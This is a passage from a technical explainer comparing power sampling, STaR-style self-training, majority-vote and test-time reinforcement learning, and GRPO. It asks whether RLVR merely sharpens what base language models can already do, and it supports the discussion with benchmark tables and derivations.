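Each round rewrites half of the text so far on average. A solution of T tokens, with N rounds per block of B tokens, therefore requires generating about NT/(4B) times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. The multiplier is 8.84 for the average MATH-500 solution of 679 tokens, and it grows with length, reaching 40 at the 3,072-token limit. Karan and Du compare this computation to one pass of reinforcement learning over a dataset of the same size with eight attempts per problem. But the sampler has to repeat the extra computation for every new question, which a trained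 model does not.

### How close it came to reinforcement learning

The trained models in the comparison were trained on the MATH training problems with GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each attempt against the average for a group of attempts at the same problem. Ordinary sampling means sampling at a temperature of 1. HumanEval is the set of 164 programming problems that OpenAI used to test Codex.

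| Model and benchmark | Ordinary sampling | Low temperature | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, MATH-500 | 49.6% | 69.0% | 74.8% | 78.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 51.2% | 57.3% | 53.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 35.3% | 38.9% | 39.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MATH-500 | 49.8% | 62.8% | 70.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, HumanEval | 32.9% | 52.4% | 62.2% | 56.1% |
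| Qwen2.5-7B, GPQA Diamond | 27.8% | 30.3% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, MATH-500 | 40.0% | 47.8% | 50.8% | 40.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, HumanEval | 21.3% | 58.5% | 73.2% | 13.4% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, GPQA Diamond | 27.3% | 29.3% | 36.4% | 35.9% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain that GRPO gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Lowering the temperature alone recovered 67%, with no extra compute. Power sampling closed 5.8 of the 9.5 points between low-temperature sampling and GRPO for this model, and 7.8 of 11.2 points for Qwen2.5-7B. Measured from either ordinary or low-temperature sampling, most of GRPO's gain on this benchmark was available from the base model without outside information.

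The wins on HumanEval are weaker evidence because GRPO had trained only on mathematics and the scores depend heavily on the test set-up. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-SMC*, got 64.0% on HumanEval from Qwen2.5-7B with ordinary sampling, nearly double Karan and Du's 32.9% and above the GRPO model's 56.1%. The most likely causes of the difference are the prompt and how each test extracts code from the response, so sharpening may raise the score partly by making the format cleaner. The Phi results are also weak evidence, since GRPO barely improved that model on mathematics and made it worse at programming.

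Karan and Du also measured how likely each method's MATH-500 solutions were under the original Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The GRPO model's solutions clustered at the very top of the range, and those from power sampling came close but were more spread out. This fits the sharpening account, because the trained model's solutions were already highly likely under the base model. Ji and colleagues found another sign of sharpening when they applied their own power sampler to DeepSeekMath models. It raised the base model's MATH-500 score from 36.2% to 46.4%, but the GRPO-trained version's only from 49.2% to 50.2%, as expected if training had already done most of the sharpening.

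With repeated attempts, power sampling did better than GRPO. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, its pass@k was higher than GRPO's at every k from 2 to 16 and converged with the base model's at the largest k. In Azizi and colleagues' test, power sampling reached about 98% at 16 attempts, while the GRPO model levelled off near 90% after seven or eight. The pattern was similar on GPQA. On HumanEval, the GRPO model stayed ahead of the base model until k = 16, perhaps because many different programs can pass the same tests. These curves compare equal numbers of attempts, but power sampling uses 8.84 times the tokens, so 16 power samples use about as many tokens as 141 ordinary ones.

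### Faster samplers

Later work has made this sampling much faster. Ji and colleagues estimate the factor ζ directly by trying eight candidate continuations at a time and sampling eight short look-aheads from each. Their method ran up to ten times faster than Metropolis–Hastings. Azizi and colleagues generate 64 candidate solutions in parallel, and whenever a few come to dominate, the sampler copies those and drops the weakest. On MATH-500, this took 1.5 to 3.1 times as long as ordinary sampling, compared with 16 to 28 times for Metropolis–Hastings on the same hardware, although the 64 candidates still use a lot of computation.

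Two other papers keep Metropolis–Hastings but change where it cuts. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) cuts only near tokens where the model was uncertain and skips blocks without such tokens, which made the sampler up to 12.6 times faster. A second paper called *Reasoning with Sampling* (Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu, 2026) cuts where uncertainty jumps from one token to the next, since a jump often marks a choice between approaches.

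For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, the samplers of Ji et al., Azizi et al. and Guo et al. scored between 75.8% and 76.1%, slightly above the original power sampler's 74.8%. In Ji et al.'s experiments, however, a plain majority vote over 16 samples scored 78.9% for this model, above both power sampling and GRPO.

### Whether the samplers reach their target

These results don't show that the power distribution is the right target, because the samplers may not reach it. *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) found that they don't with realistic amounts of computation. In the parallel method, 64 candidates fell to the equivalent of about eight within 64 tokens, and the final set had only six distinct beginnings. Raising α from 1.5 to 4 should have changed the likelihood of the outputs a lot, but hardly changed it. At high α, the Metropolis–Hastings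 sampler behaved like a hill climber, accepting a revision only when it was more likely than the current text.

If so, a cruder search for likely text should do about as well. Talwar and colleagues generated 16 candidate solutions at low temperature, and after every 64 tokens kept the four with the highest probability and copied them. Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on MATH-500 this way, compared with 70.6% for the parallel power sampler and 63.1% for low temperature alone. Ordinary best-of-N, which generates 16 complete solutions and keeps the one with the highest average log-probability per token, scored 67.2%. On this benchmark, simple selection therefore recovered most of the power sampler's gain over low temperature alone when applied to complete solutions, and nearly all of it when applied during generation.

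Talwar and colleagues then tested the power distribution without a sampler by training models to match it, using only the base model's log-probability as the reward. Qwen2.5-7B collapsed into overly short responses. Every extra token multiplies a text's probability by a number below 1, so the power distribution favours short texts. Suppose two solutions have 100 and 200 tokens, and every token has probability 0.95. The shorter solution is about 170 times as likely under the base model, and about 800 million times as likely with α = 4. The approximate samplers avoid this collapse because they don't reach the power distribution. The instruction-tuned version of the same model, which had already learned how long an answer should be, kept its responses to a sensible length and scored 78.4%, against 76.9% with the parallel sampler.

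Mild sharpening (α = 1.5) raised the instruction-tuned model's pass@k at large k, so it brought out solutions that the model had rarely produced before. Stronger sharpening lowered pass@k.

Sharpening can also make voting less accurate. Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, drew eight ordinary samples per problem and weighted each by p(x)³ to estimate the power distribution with α = 4. Across three models and three benchmarks, the weighted vote did worse than an unweighted one in seven of the nine combinations, including all six in mathematics and physics. The largest drop was 18.5 points, from 34.1% to 15.7%, for a 4-billion-parameter Nemotron model on LiveAoPSBench, a mathematics benchmark. The weighted vote was also less accurate there than a single random sample, which scored 21.5%.

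In one representative case, the average probability of a correct solution rose from 43.3% to 46.4%, but the right answer's average lead over the strongest wrong answer fell from 13 points to minus 7. The same thing happened in the example with 12 and 15, where one likely chain outweighed many moderately likely ones that agreed with each other. However, cubing probabilities often gives one of the eight samples almost all the weight, so the test is closer to choosing the most likely of eight solutions than to a real vote over eight power samples.

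### A stronger trained model and harder problems

In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. They trained three base models with GRPO on DAPO-Math-17k, a larger set of mathematics problems, and ran Karan and Du's sampler on the same base models with α = 4, 16 blocks and ten rounds per block. They limited every method to 8,192 tokens and used a temperature of 0.6 for the ordinary samples.

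| Model and benchmark | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base, MATH-500 | 71.8% | 71.1% | 73.5% | 84.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, MATH-500 | 74.6% | 76.0% | 78.5% | 89.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH-500 | 46.8% | 46.2% | 49.7% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2024 | 16.7% | 10.0% | 9.6% | 23.1% |
| Qwen3-4B-Base, AIME 2025 | 13.3% | 9.6% | 13.8% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 20.0% | 16.7% | 26.7% |
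| Qwen3-8B-Base, AIME 2025 | 23.3% | 20.8% | 20.4% | 26.3% |

On MATH-500, power sampling recovered 18%, 19% and 27% of the gain from GRPO. It mostly made the smaller Qwen model more reliable on problems the model could already solve. Over eight attempts, power sampling solved 400 of the 500 problems and ordinary sampling solved 408. Power sampling solved only two problems that ordinary sampling did not.

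Power sampling gave no consistent gain on the AIME. It beat ordinary sampling in one of the four cases, and there it only matched greedy decoding. It also raised the share of responses without a final answer from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share that ended in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is a known problem when a search favors likely text, because a phrase becomes more predictable each time it recurs.

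### Why the results differ

The choice of baseline explains part of the disagreement. Karan and Du's 87% is measured against sampling at a temperature of 1, so it includes improvement that lowering the temperature alone would have produced. Measured against low-temperature sampling, the share of the gain recovered was 61% and 70% for their two Qwen models, which is still far more than 18 to 27%.

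Zhang and colleagues' GRPO models were also slightly harder to match, gaining about 13 points over their baseline on MATH-500, compared with 9.5 and 11.2 over low temperature in the earlier study. Most of the remaining difference comes from the sampler, which added 2.4 to 3.5 points in the new tests and 5.8 to 7.8 in the old ones. Both studies used the same benchmark, so problem difficulty can't explain this. Block size is one possible reason. If 16 equal blocks span 8,192 tokens, each has 512 tokens instead of 192, and a 679-token solution gets about 20 rounds of revision instead of 40.

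What the training taught may matter more. Karan and Du's GRPO model wrote MATH-500 solutions averaging 671 tokens, barely more than the base model's 600. While Zhang and colleagues trained their smaller Qwen model, the median length of its attempts grew from 521 to 3,917 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model averaged about 6,500 tokens, twice as many as its base model. Power sampling could plausibly imitate the first kind of training but is poorly suited to imitating the second, because it penalises every additional token. Azizi and colleagues saw a related problem with Qwen3-4B, which had already been trained for long reasoning. Strong sharpening from the first token tended to cut the reasoning short, so they phased it in over the first 100 tokens.

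Long solutions are also harder for the sampler to revise. Zhou and colleagues point out that a solution usually depends on a few early choices, such as whether to prove something by induction or by contradiction, and that a random cut rarely falls early enough to change them. If a model settles on its approach within the first 50 tokens of an 8,192-token solution, one cut has a 0.6% chance of reopening that choice, and ten cuts have a 6% chance. Even then, the sampler may reject the new approach as too unlikely. In a simplified model of reasoning, Zhou and colleagues prove that the number of rounds their own sampler needs depends on the number of decisions, whereas with uniformly random cuts it can grow with the number of tokens.

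Their sampler consistently outscored both uniform cuts and RL-trained models on four benchmarks, including the 2026 AIME. This makes it unlikely that power sampling simply can't solve competition problems, and suggests that poor mixing, meaning slow movement between different approaches, contributed to Zhang and colleagues' negative result. But the two studies used different trained models, so much of the gap to Zhang and colleagues' GRPO models might remain even with better mixing.

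### What a failed sampler shows about the base model

When power sampling fails to match reinforcement learning, that is evidence that training does more to the base model's probabilities than this sampler does, but it doesn't show that the base model lacks the solutions. The sampler may have approximated its target distribution poorly, or that distribution may favour wrong solutions. If a model solves a problem in 2% of attempts and its wrong solutions are individually more likely than its right ones, perfect power sampling will make the right ones even rarer. RLVR can raise that 2% because it checks attempts against an answer key.

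Zhang and colleagues' experiments give evidence that the base model had more ability than power sampling drew out. On 120 AIME problems from four years, their smaller Qwen model got 10% right on an average attempt but solved 30% at least once in 16 attempts. It could also write most of a successful solution, since using the GRPO-trained model's preferred token at about 4% of positions recovered roughly nine tenths of the gain from GRPO. But those tokens came from a model trained with an answer key, so this second result doesn't show that the base model could have found them on its own.

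## The self-taught reasoner: training a model on its own correct solutions

Power sampling has to repeat its work for every new question, and it can't tell a wrong solution from a right one when the model gives both high probability. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR) avoids both problems by checking a model's solutions against an answer key and training the model on those that pass. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues introduced the method in *STaR* (2022) using GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters that is very weak by current standards. Because GPT-J started so low, their experiments are still useful for seeing whether repeated training on a model's own output takes it beyond its initial abilities.

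### The loop

STaR needs a large set of questions with final answers, and a few examples (ten, for instance) that also include a chain of thought, which Zelikman and colleagues call a rationale.

1. **Generate.** The current model reads the worked examples and a question, then writes a rationale and an answer. It does this once per question, at low temperature.
2. **Filter.** The program keeps each rationale whose answer matches the key.
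3. **Fine-tune.** The program trains the original model on the kept rationales.
4. **Repeat.** The newly trained model becomes the current model and goes back to step 1, until accuracy stops rising.

Step 3 starts from the original weights every time, which limits overfitting and means that only text passes from one round to the next. Even after 16 rounds, the final model is the original GPT-J fine-tuned once, on solutions that the previous round's model wrote.

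Suppose the model samples many rationales for one question, a share s of them reach the right answer, and fine-tuning fits those exactly. A correct rationale that had probability p now has probability p/s, and the wrong ones have probability zero. If s is 2%, one round would raise the model's accuracy on that question to 100%. But a question with no correct rationale among the samples supplies no training example, so the model can improve on it only if training on other questions happens to help. Once that stops happening, the loop stalls, because it trains only on questions the model can already solve.

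### Rationalization

When the model gets a question wrong, Zelikman and colleagues show it the correct answer and have it write a justification, a method they call rationalization. For example, one question asks where you put your grapes just before checking out, and offers five options. If the model gets it wrong, the program asks again with "grocery cart" marked as correct. The model might then write that the answer should be a place where people put groceries before they pay. If this second attempt ends in the right answer, the program deletes the hint and adds the question and justification to the training set, as if the model had needed no help.

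With the hint, the model samples rationales given both the question and the answer, instead of the question alone. A rationale that is very rare without the hint may be common with it. The hint also supplies more outside information than a one-bit verdict does. For example, the sum of two random five-digit numbers carries about 17 bits.

Zelikman and colleagues found that sampling at higher temperatures (0.5 and 0.7) to reach unsolved questions consistently produced worse models than the plain loop. More of the solutions reached the right answer through wrong reasoning, and training on them harmed the model. On addition problems, the written working gradually became meaningless.

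### Commonsense questions and word problems

CommonsenseQA consists of everyday questions with five options each, like the one about grapes. In the table, "few-shot" means GPT-J saw worked examples in its prompt and had no further training.

| Method | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Few-shot, answer only | 20.9% | 3.0% |
| Few-shot, with rationale | 36.6% | 3.1% |
| Fine-tuned to give the answer directly | 60.0% | 5.8% |
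| STaR without rationalization | 68.8% | 10.1% |
| STaR with rationalization | 72.5% | 10.7% |

On CommonsenseQA, STaR nearly doubled the few-shot score and came close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger. Much of this gain doesn't depend on reasoning, though. Fine-tuning on bare answers raised GPT-J from chance level to 60.0%. STaR scored 12.5 points higher than that, which is the fairest measure of what the rationales added. Filtering by correct answer is also weak on this benchmark, because a random guess passes one time in five. Some of the kept rationales only restated the question and asserted that the answer fitted it.

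The rationales did get somewhat better. Zelikman and colleagues showed crowdworkers rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after training. The crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher.

On GSM8K, the score more than tripled but stayed low. Without rationalization, the loop ended up training on only 25% of the questions. Rationalization supplied examples for another 0.5%. The score was 10.1% without rationalization and 10.7% with it, a difference of about eight test questions. Being given the answer probably helps little when a model can't work out which quantities to combine.

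### Addition over many rounds

The addition experiment is the best test of whether reweighting can produce something new. GPT-J had to add two numbers of one to five digits, writing out the working column by column with the carry after each. Zelikman and colleagues generated 50,000 sums and used 10,000 of them in each round. At the start, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right, and almost none of the longer ones. With rationalization, two-digit accuracy reached 32% after one round. After 16 rounds, accuracy over all five lengths was 89.5%.

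Without rationalization, the model generally did badly on sums of a given length until it had become good at sums one digit shorter. A simple calculation shows how training on short sums can help with longer ones. Suppose the model gets each column right independently and with the same probability. If it scores 1% on two-digit sums, it gets each column right 10% of the time and a five-digit sum right about once in 100,000 attempts. If it scores 32% on two-digit sums, it gets each column right 57% of the time and a five-digit sum right about 6% of the time, even if the training set contained no five-digit solutions. The next round of sampling would then produce many correct five-digit solutions to train on.

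The final model may be able to do things the first one couldn't, even though each round only reweights what the current model can produce. Training on one sum changes the weights that the model uses for all the others, and the next round samples from the changed model. The loop very likely enabled the model to solve long sums that the first model couldn't have solved in a realistic number of attempts. In a further run, Zelikman and colleagues added longer sums at about the 20th round. The model then solved many 9- and 10-digit sums, although it had never trained on numbers that long. There are far too many such sums to memorise, so it must have learned something like a general procedure.

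However, GPT-J got that procedure from its prompt, which contained ten fully worked sums for each length, carries included. The loop trained it to apply reliably a method that people had written down. It may also have failed at first partly because the layout was unfamiliar. Its low initial score came from one attempt per sum, so it doesn't show how often repeated sampling would have succeeded.

The correct answers also contributed a good deal. GPT-J reached 76.3% accuracy when Zelikman and colleagues trained it on 10,000 sums with answers but no working. The comparison favors STaR, because its 16 random draws of 10,000 would cover about 97% of the 50,000 sums. The written working probably did help, but answers alone could teach this model most of five-digit addition.

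### How good the first model must be

The smaller GPT-2 could not start the loop, even on addition. Chang, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *RL-STaR*, worked out mathematically what a starting model needs, for a simplified loop without rationalization. Each step of a solution has M options, of which one is right, and the model picks the right one with probability

(1 + (M − 1)δ) / M,

where δ is 0 for pure guessing and approaches 1 for a perfect model.

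Their smallest example has two steps with two options each, and two wrong steps cancel out to give the right answer. If the model has values δ₁ and δ₂ for the two steps, then after one round both steps have the value

(δ₁ + δ₂) / (1 + δ₁δ₂).

Take δ = 0.1 for both, so that the model gets each step right 55% of the time. It gets both steps right in about 30% of attempts and both wrong in about 20%. The filter keeps both kinds, so about 60% of the solutions it keeps are sound. The next model gets each step right 60% of the time, and the following rounds raise this to 69%, 83%, 96% and 99.8%. After five rounds, faulty solutions have almost disappeared from the training set, even though no one checked the steps.

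If the model guesses at one step but is above chance at the other, training improves the step it guesses at. If it guesses at both, neither improves, because sound and faulty solutions reach the right answer equally often and the filter can't favor the sound ones. Chang and colleagues prove that, for any number of steps, the loop converges on perfect reasoning if at most one step starts at chance and makes no progress if two do. A nonzero probability of producing a correct solution is therefore not enough for the loop to work, even with unlimited samples.

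The guarantee for a single step at chance can be very weak. After one round, that step's δ equals the product of the other steps' δ values. In a ten-step solution whose other nine steps each have δ = 0.2, this is about one in two million, too small to show up in any real training set.

Chang and colleagues also ran the loop on small tasks such as converting numbers to binary. They trained GPT-2 from scratch on noisy solutions to set its starting skill at each step. The loop then raised its accuracy to nearly perfect when it started at chance on no more than one step, but not when it started at chance on two. This suggests that Zelikman and colleagues' GPT-2 failed because it knew too little about addition at the start, not because a network of that size can't learn from the loop. But each step in these tasks had at most 64 options, and the researchers let the model choose only valid ones.

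### Self-training on majority votes

In STaR, the answer key is the main source of outside information once the loop is running. Wang and colleagues, who introduced self-consistency, suggested that voting could produce training data instead. Huang, Gu and colleagues (2022) tried this with PaLM-540B in *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve*. The model wrote 32 solutions to each GSM8K training question. The researchers kept all the solutions that ended in the most common answer, whether or not it was correct, and fine-tuned the model on them once.

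| PaLM-540B on GSM8K | One solution | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 56.5% | 74.4% |
| After training on its own new questions | 66.2% | 78.1% |
| After training on the real questions | 73.5% | 82.1% |

After fine-tuning, a single solution from the model was almost as accurate as a vote had been before. Fine-tuning had moved most of the benefit of voting into the weights, so this part of the improvement is sharpening. Huang and colleagues also found that voting now worked best at temperature 1.2 instead of 0.7, probably because training had made the model's outputs less varied.

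The rise in the majority vote's accuracy, from 74.4% to 82.1%, is harder to explain as sharpening alone. If training had only made each test question's most common answer more common, that accuracy would not have changed. For some questions the most common answer must have changed from wrong to right, even though training used no answer key. The most likely explanation is again transfer between questions. Voting removes many careless errors from the training solutions, and a model that makes fewer such errors will do better on questions where they used to win the vote. The vote improved even when PaLM wrote its own training questions from ten real ones, so very little of the information behind the gain can have come from outside the model.

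### Test-time reinforcement learning

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) turned the vote into a reward for reinforcement learning and trained the model directly on the test questions, without their answers. In each round, the model writes 64 solutions to a question. Solutions that agree with the majority answer get a reward of 1 and the rest get 0, and GRPO updates the weights using 32 of the 64. The updated model writes the solutions for the next vote.

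For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on the 2024 AIME and from 46.7% to 83.4% on MATH-500. It fell slightly on GPQA Diamond, from 29.1% to 27.7%. On MATH-500, the learning curve came close to that of a model trained on the same questions with their true answers. The trained models were also more accurate than the original models' votes. The 1.5-billion-parameter version's average single-attempt accuracy on AMC, another set of competition problems, ended more than 20 points above the original model's vote over 16 attempts.

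Part of the gain probably came from tidier output. On the easiest of MATH-500's five levels, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 25.9% to 71.2% while its average response shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624. To improve that much after training only on its own votes, the model must already have known most of the mathematics. On the hardest level it improved less, from 22.3% to 39.2%. Zuo and colleagues attribute such differences to a lack of prior knowledge. On the AIME, Mistral-Nemo fell from 0.8% to zero.

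At the start of training on the AIME, the vote was right on only 37% of the problems, yet 92% of the individual rewards were correct. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the variety of wrong answers. Suppose a model gives the right answer in 10% of attempts, one wrong answer in 17%, and scattered wrong answers in the other 73%. The vote picks the 17% answer, but the scattered answers still get zero reward, as they should, so 73% of the rewards are correct. Even so, only wrong solutions get a reward on that question, so progress must come mainly from questions where the vote is right.

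Training can then make a popular error permanent. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a wrong answer that won the first vote and gained a larger share with each round, and proposes checking answers with an outside tool before they count. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) separates this error from a second kind, in which the model's most likely answer is right but loses the vote because there are too few samples. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds that keeping only the winning answer discards information about the other solutions.

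### Many samples, wrong solutions and ordinary text

Other successors keep an outside check and change a different part of STaR. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) changes how the loop finds solutions. Its method, ReST-EM, samples 32 solutions per mathematics problem at a temperature of 0.7, keeps up to ten correct ones, and drops rationalization. In early tests, showing the model the answer produced many more solutions with a right answer and wrong reasoning, the same fault Zelikman and colleagues found in high-temperature sampling. The two groups used very different models and tasks, and the later group's much stronger PaLM 2 models could find sound solutions by sampling, which GPT-J often couldn't.

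Repeating the process added little here. On MATH, the larger PaLM 2 model scored 41.9% after three rounds, against 40.3% after one round with three times as many samples. On APPS, a set of programming problems, a second round lowered the test score. Accuracy on the training problems kept rising, which points to overfitting. Repetition may have helped much more with addition because learning sums of one length prepares the model for the next, while competition problems don't build on each other as clearly.

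Singh and colleagues' other results are consistent with a mixture of elicitation and some wider improvement. The gains were largest on problems that the base model already solved in 25–75% of attempts, and smaller on those it solved less often. When trained on one solution per question, the model learned more from its own solutions than from human ones, perhaps because its own were closer to how it already wrote. But the trained model had a higher pass@k than the base model at every k tested, and its score when answers were chosen by a vote over 64 samples rose from 44.0% to 48.8%.

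Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *V-STaR*, used the wrong solutions, which STaR throws away. They trained a second model, the verifier, on pairs of right and wrong solutions to the same problem, so that it would score the right one higher. At test time, the verifier picks one of 64 candidates. With Llama 2 models, V-STaR beat earlier self-training and verification methods by 6 to 17 points in mathematics and 4 to 12 in programming. The comparison with plain self-training favors V-STaR, because the self-trained models got a single attempt. Repeating the loop helped the verifier more than the model that wrote the solutions, and on one programming benchmark a fourth round added just 0.3 points.

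*Quiet-STaR* (2024) trains the model on general web text instead of a set of questions. The model writes a short thought after every token, and training favors thoughts that help it predict the text that follows, rather than thoughts that lead to correct answers on a test. The method therefore needs no answer key and can use almost any writing. A later version, *Fast Quiet-STaR* (2025), ends with a stage of reinforcement learning that trains the model to predict without writing the thoughts.

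Variants also differ in whether each round starts from the base model, as STaR does, or from the last round's weights (*AdaSTaR*, 2025). Singh and colleagues found that the two approaches scored similarly on APPS, but starting from the base model gave much better results on HumanEval, which the model had not trained on. Continuing from the last round's weights seems to fit a model more closely to its training problems.

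### STaR on newer models

In *EPICAR*, Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) ran three rounds of STaR on newer models, using the MATH dataset. They also measured calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its actual share of correct answers. They estimated confidence by asking the model whether its answer was correct and comparing the probabilities it gave to "yes" and "no".

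| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Calibration error before | Calibration error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-1B | 3.3% | 3.5% | 0.841 | 0.838 |
| Llama-3-3B | 7.6% | 7.4% | 0.376 | 0.382 |
| Llama-3-8B | 13.3% | 13.5% | 0.496 | 0.494 |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 41.4% | 38.2% | 0.101 | 0.124 |
| Qwen-3-4B | 40.7% | 43.2% | 0.093 | 0.273 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 45.9% | 49.5% | 0.196 | 0.179 |

The gains are far smaller than GPT-J's, and two models got worse. The loop ran for only three rounds, but the larger Qwen models, which started out much better at mathematics, gained the most. This fits the other evidence that the loop needs a model that already has some skill.

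Yeom and colleagues argue that training only on correct solutions makes models overconfident because they never see incorrect ones, but their results only partly support this. Calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, got much worse for Qwen-3-4B, but hardly changed for the Llama models and improved slightly for Qwen-3-8B. Despite its worse calibration, Qwen-3-4B became better at giving its correct answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

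Their remedy is to keep the wrong solutions and train the model to answer "no" when asked whether they are correct. This cut calibration error to 0.137 for Qwen-3-4B, whose accuracy was 43.5%, and to 0.108 for Llama-3-3B. For Qwen-3-1.7B, it raised accuracy to 42.3% but nearly tripled the original calibration error, to 0.297.

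## What a reinforcement learning update changes

STaR fine-tunes a model in rounds and discards the solutions that fail the check. RLVR changes the weights in smaller, more frequent steps and also uses the failed solutions. If each problem is considered alone, the mathematics supports the view that such training only reweights solutions the model could already produce, but the argument needs several assumptions that don't hold in real training.

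### One step of GRPO

GRPO comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). With a right-or-wrong verifier, one step works as follows.

1. **Sample.** The current model writes a group of G rollouts for a problem. *DeepSeekMath* used 64.
2. **Check.** The verifier gives each rollout a reward r of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong.
3. **Compare.** The program computes each rollout's advantage, A_i = (r_i − mean) / standard deviation, with both statistics taken over the group.
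4. **Update.** The program moves the weights a small distance in the direction (1/G) Σ_i A_i ∇ log π(y_i | x). Here π(y_i | x) is the probability that the model gives rollout y_i on problem x, and ∇ log π is the change in the weights that raises it fastest.

The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so every token in the rollout gets the same advantage, including tokens in steps that didn't help. The full algorithm also divides by the rollout's length, limits how far one batch can move a token's probability, and subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model.

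*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that an attempt's advantage is entirely relative to the other attempts at the same prompt. In a group of eight with one success, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The success gets an advantage of 0.875/0.33, or about 2.65, and each failure gets −0.38.

| Successes in a group of eight | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
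|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. On a problem the model solves in 2% of attempts, every rollout fails in 85% of groups of eight and 27% of groups of 64. At a success rate of one in 10,000, every rollout fails in more than 99% of groups of 64, which is why some training schedules begin with easier problems.

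The check covers only the final answer. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO still favours sound reasoning on average if sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than unsound reasoning does.

### STaR's filter in the same formula

Replacing the advantage with a weight of 1 for correct rollouts and 0 for wrong ones turns the update into fine-tuning on correct solutions. Zelikman and colleagues described STaR this way, as an approximation to reinforcement learning that discards the gradient of every wrong solution. It is an approximation because STaR samples one low-temperature solution per question and takes many gradient steps on the same batch.

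For a single problem with fresh rollouts, the filter and GRPO push the weights in the same direction on average, apart from GRPO's adjustment for length. ∇ log π averages to zero over everything the model might write, so making wrong rollouts less likely has the same average effect as making right ones more likely. The methods differ in the size of the push and in how any one group of rollouts changes the weights.

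*DeepSeekMath* compared three ways of training a model with 1.3 billion parameters. Training on correct solutions sampled once from the starting model initially worked about as well as training on fresh ones from the current model, but fell behind later. GRPO beat both, but we can't tell how much of its gain came from penalising failures, because the GRPO run also replaced the right-or-wrong check with graded scores from a trained reward model.

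### The optimum under a KL penalty

The penalty for drifting is usually a KL divergence. For a base model q and a new model π, it is KL(π‖q) = Σ_y π(y) log(π(y)/q(y)), which is zero when the two are identical and grows as they separate. Suppose training could choose any distribution over the solutions y to one problem, and had to maximise

E_π[r(y)] − (1/β) KL(π‖q),

where E_π[r(y)] is the average reward and a larger β means a weaker penalty. The best choice is

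π*(y) = q(y) exp(β r(y)) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, rearrange this formula to express q in terms of π*, and substitute it into the objective. The reward terms cancel, leaving (1/β)[log Z − KL(π‖π*)]. Since Z is fixed and a KL divergence is never negative, the maximum is at π = π*. Wu and colleagues derive this for right-or-wrong rewards, and *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives the same short proof for rewards in general.

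With a reward of 0 or 1, the exponential multiplies the probability of every correct solution by exp(β) and that of every wrong one by 1. Suppose correct solutions to a problem have 2% of the probability and exp(β) is 49 (β ≈ 3.9). The correct solutions then have a total weight of 0.02 × 49 = 0.98, and the wrong ones also have 0.98, so after division by Z = 1.96 each group has 50% of the probability. This gives an objective of 0.17. Leaving the model unchanged would give 0.02, and moving all the probability to correct solutions would give roughly zero, because the penalty would cancel the reward.

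If correct solutions start with a probability of 0.0001%, the same factor raises it to only 0.005%, and if they start at 0%, they stay there. The update also doesn't change the odds of one correct solution relative to another. Two that start at 1.5% and 0.5% end at 37.5% and 12.5%, which is still three to one.

This is the formal case for calling RLVR sharpening, but the exact zero matters little, because a softmax gives every finite text some probability. The penalty also doesn't have to keep the model close to its base. *DeepSeekMath* set the penalty's weight, 1/β, to 0.04. With a plain 0-or-1 reward, that makes the factor exp(25), or about 72 billion, which is enough to raise a correct solution's probability from one in ten billion to 88%. Training would never get that far, because no realistic number of rollouts would include such a solution. The main limit on RLVR for a single hard problem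 is therefore sampling.

Wu and colleagues also prove that this ideal reweighting cannot lower pass@k, since it never reduces the total probability of correct solutions. Yet they found that ProRL-1.5B-v2, a small model trained with prolonged RLVR, failed 175 questions that its base model had solved within the sampling budget, and solved only 48 that the base model had not. Some of these differences will be due to sampling luck, but the imbalance suggests that real training doesn't simply bring the model to the optimum on each problem.

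### Theorems on sharpening and coverage

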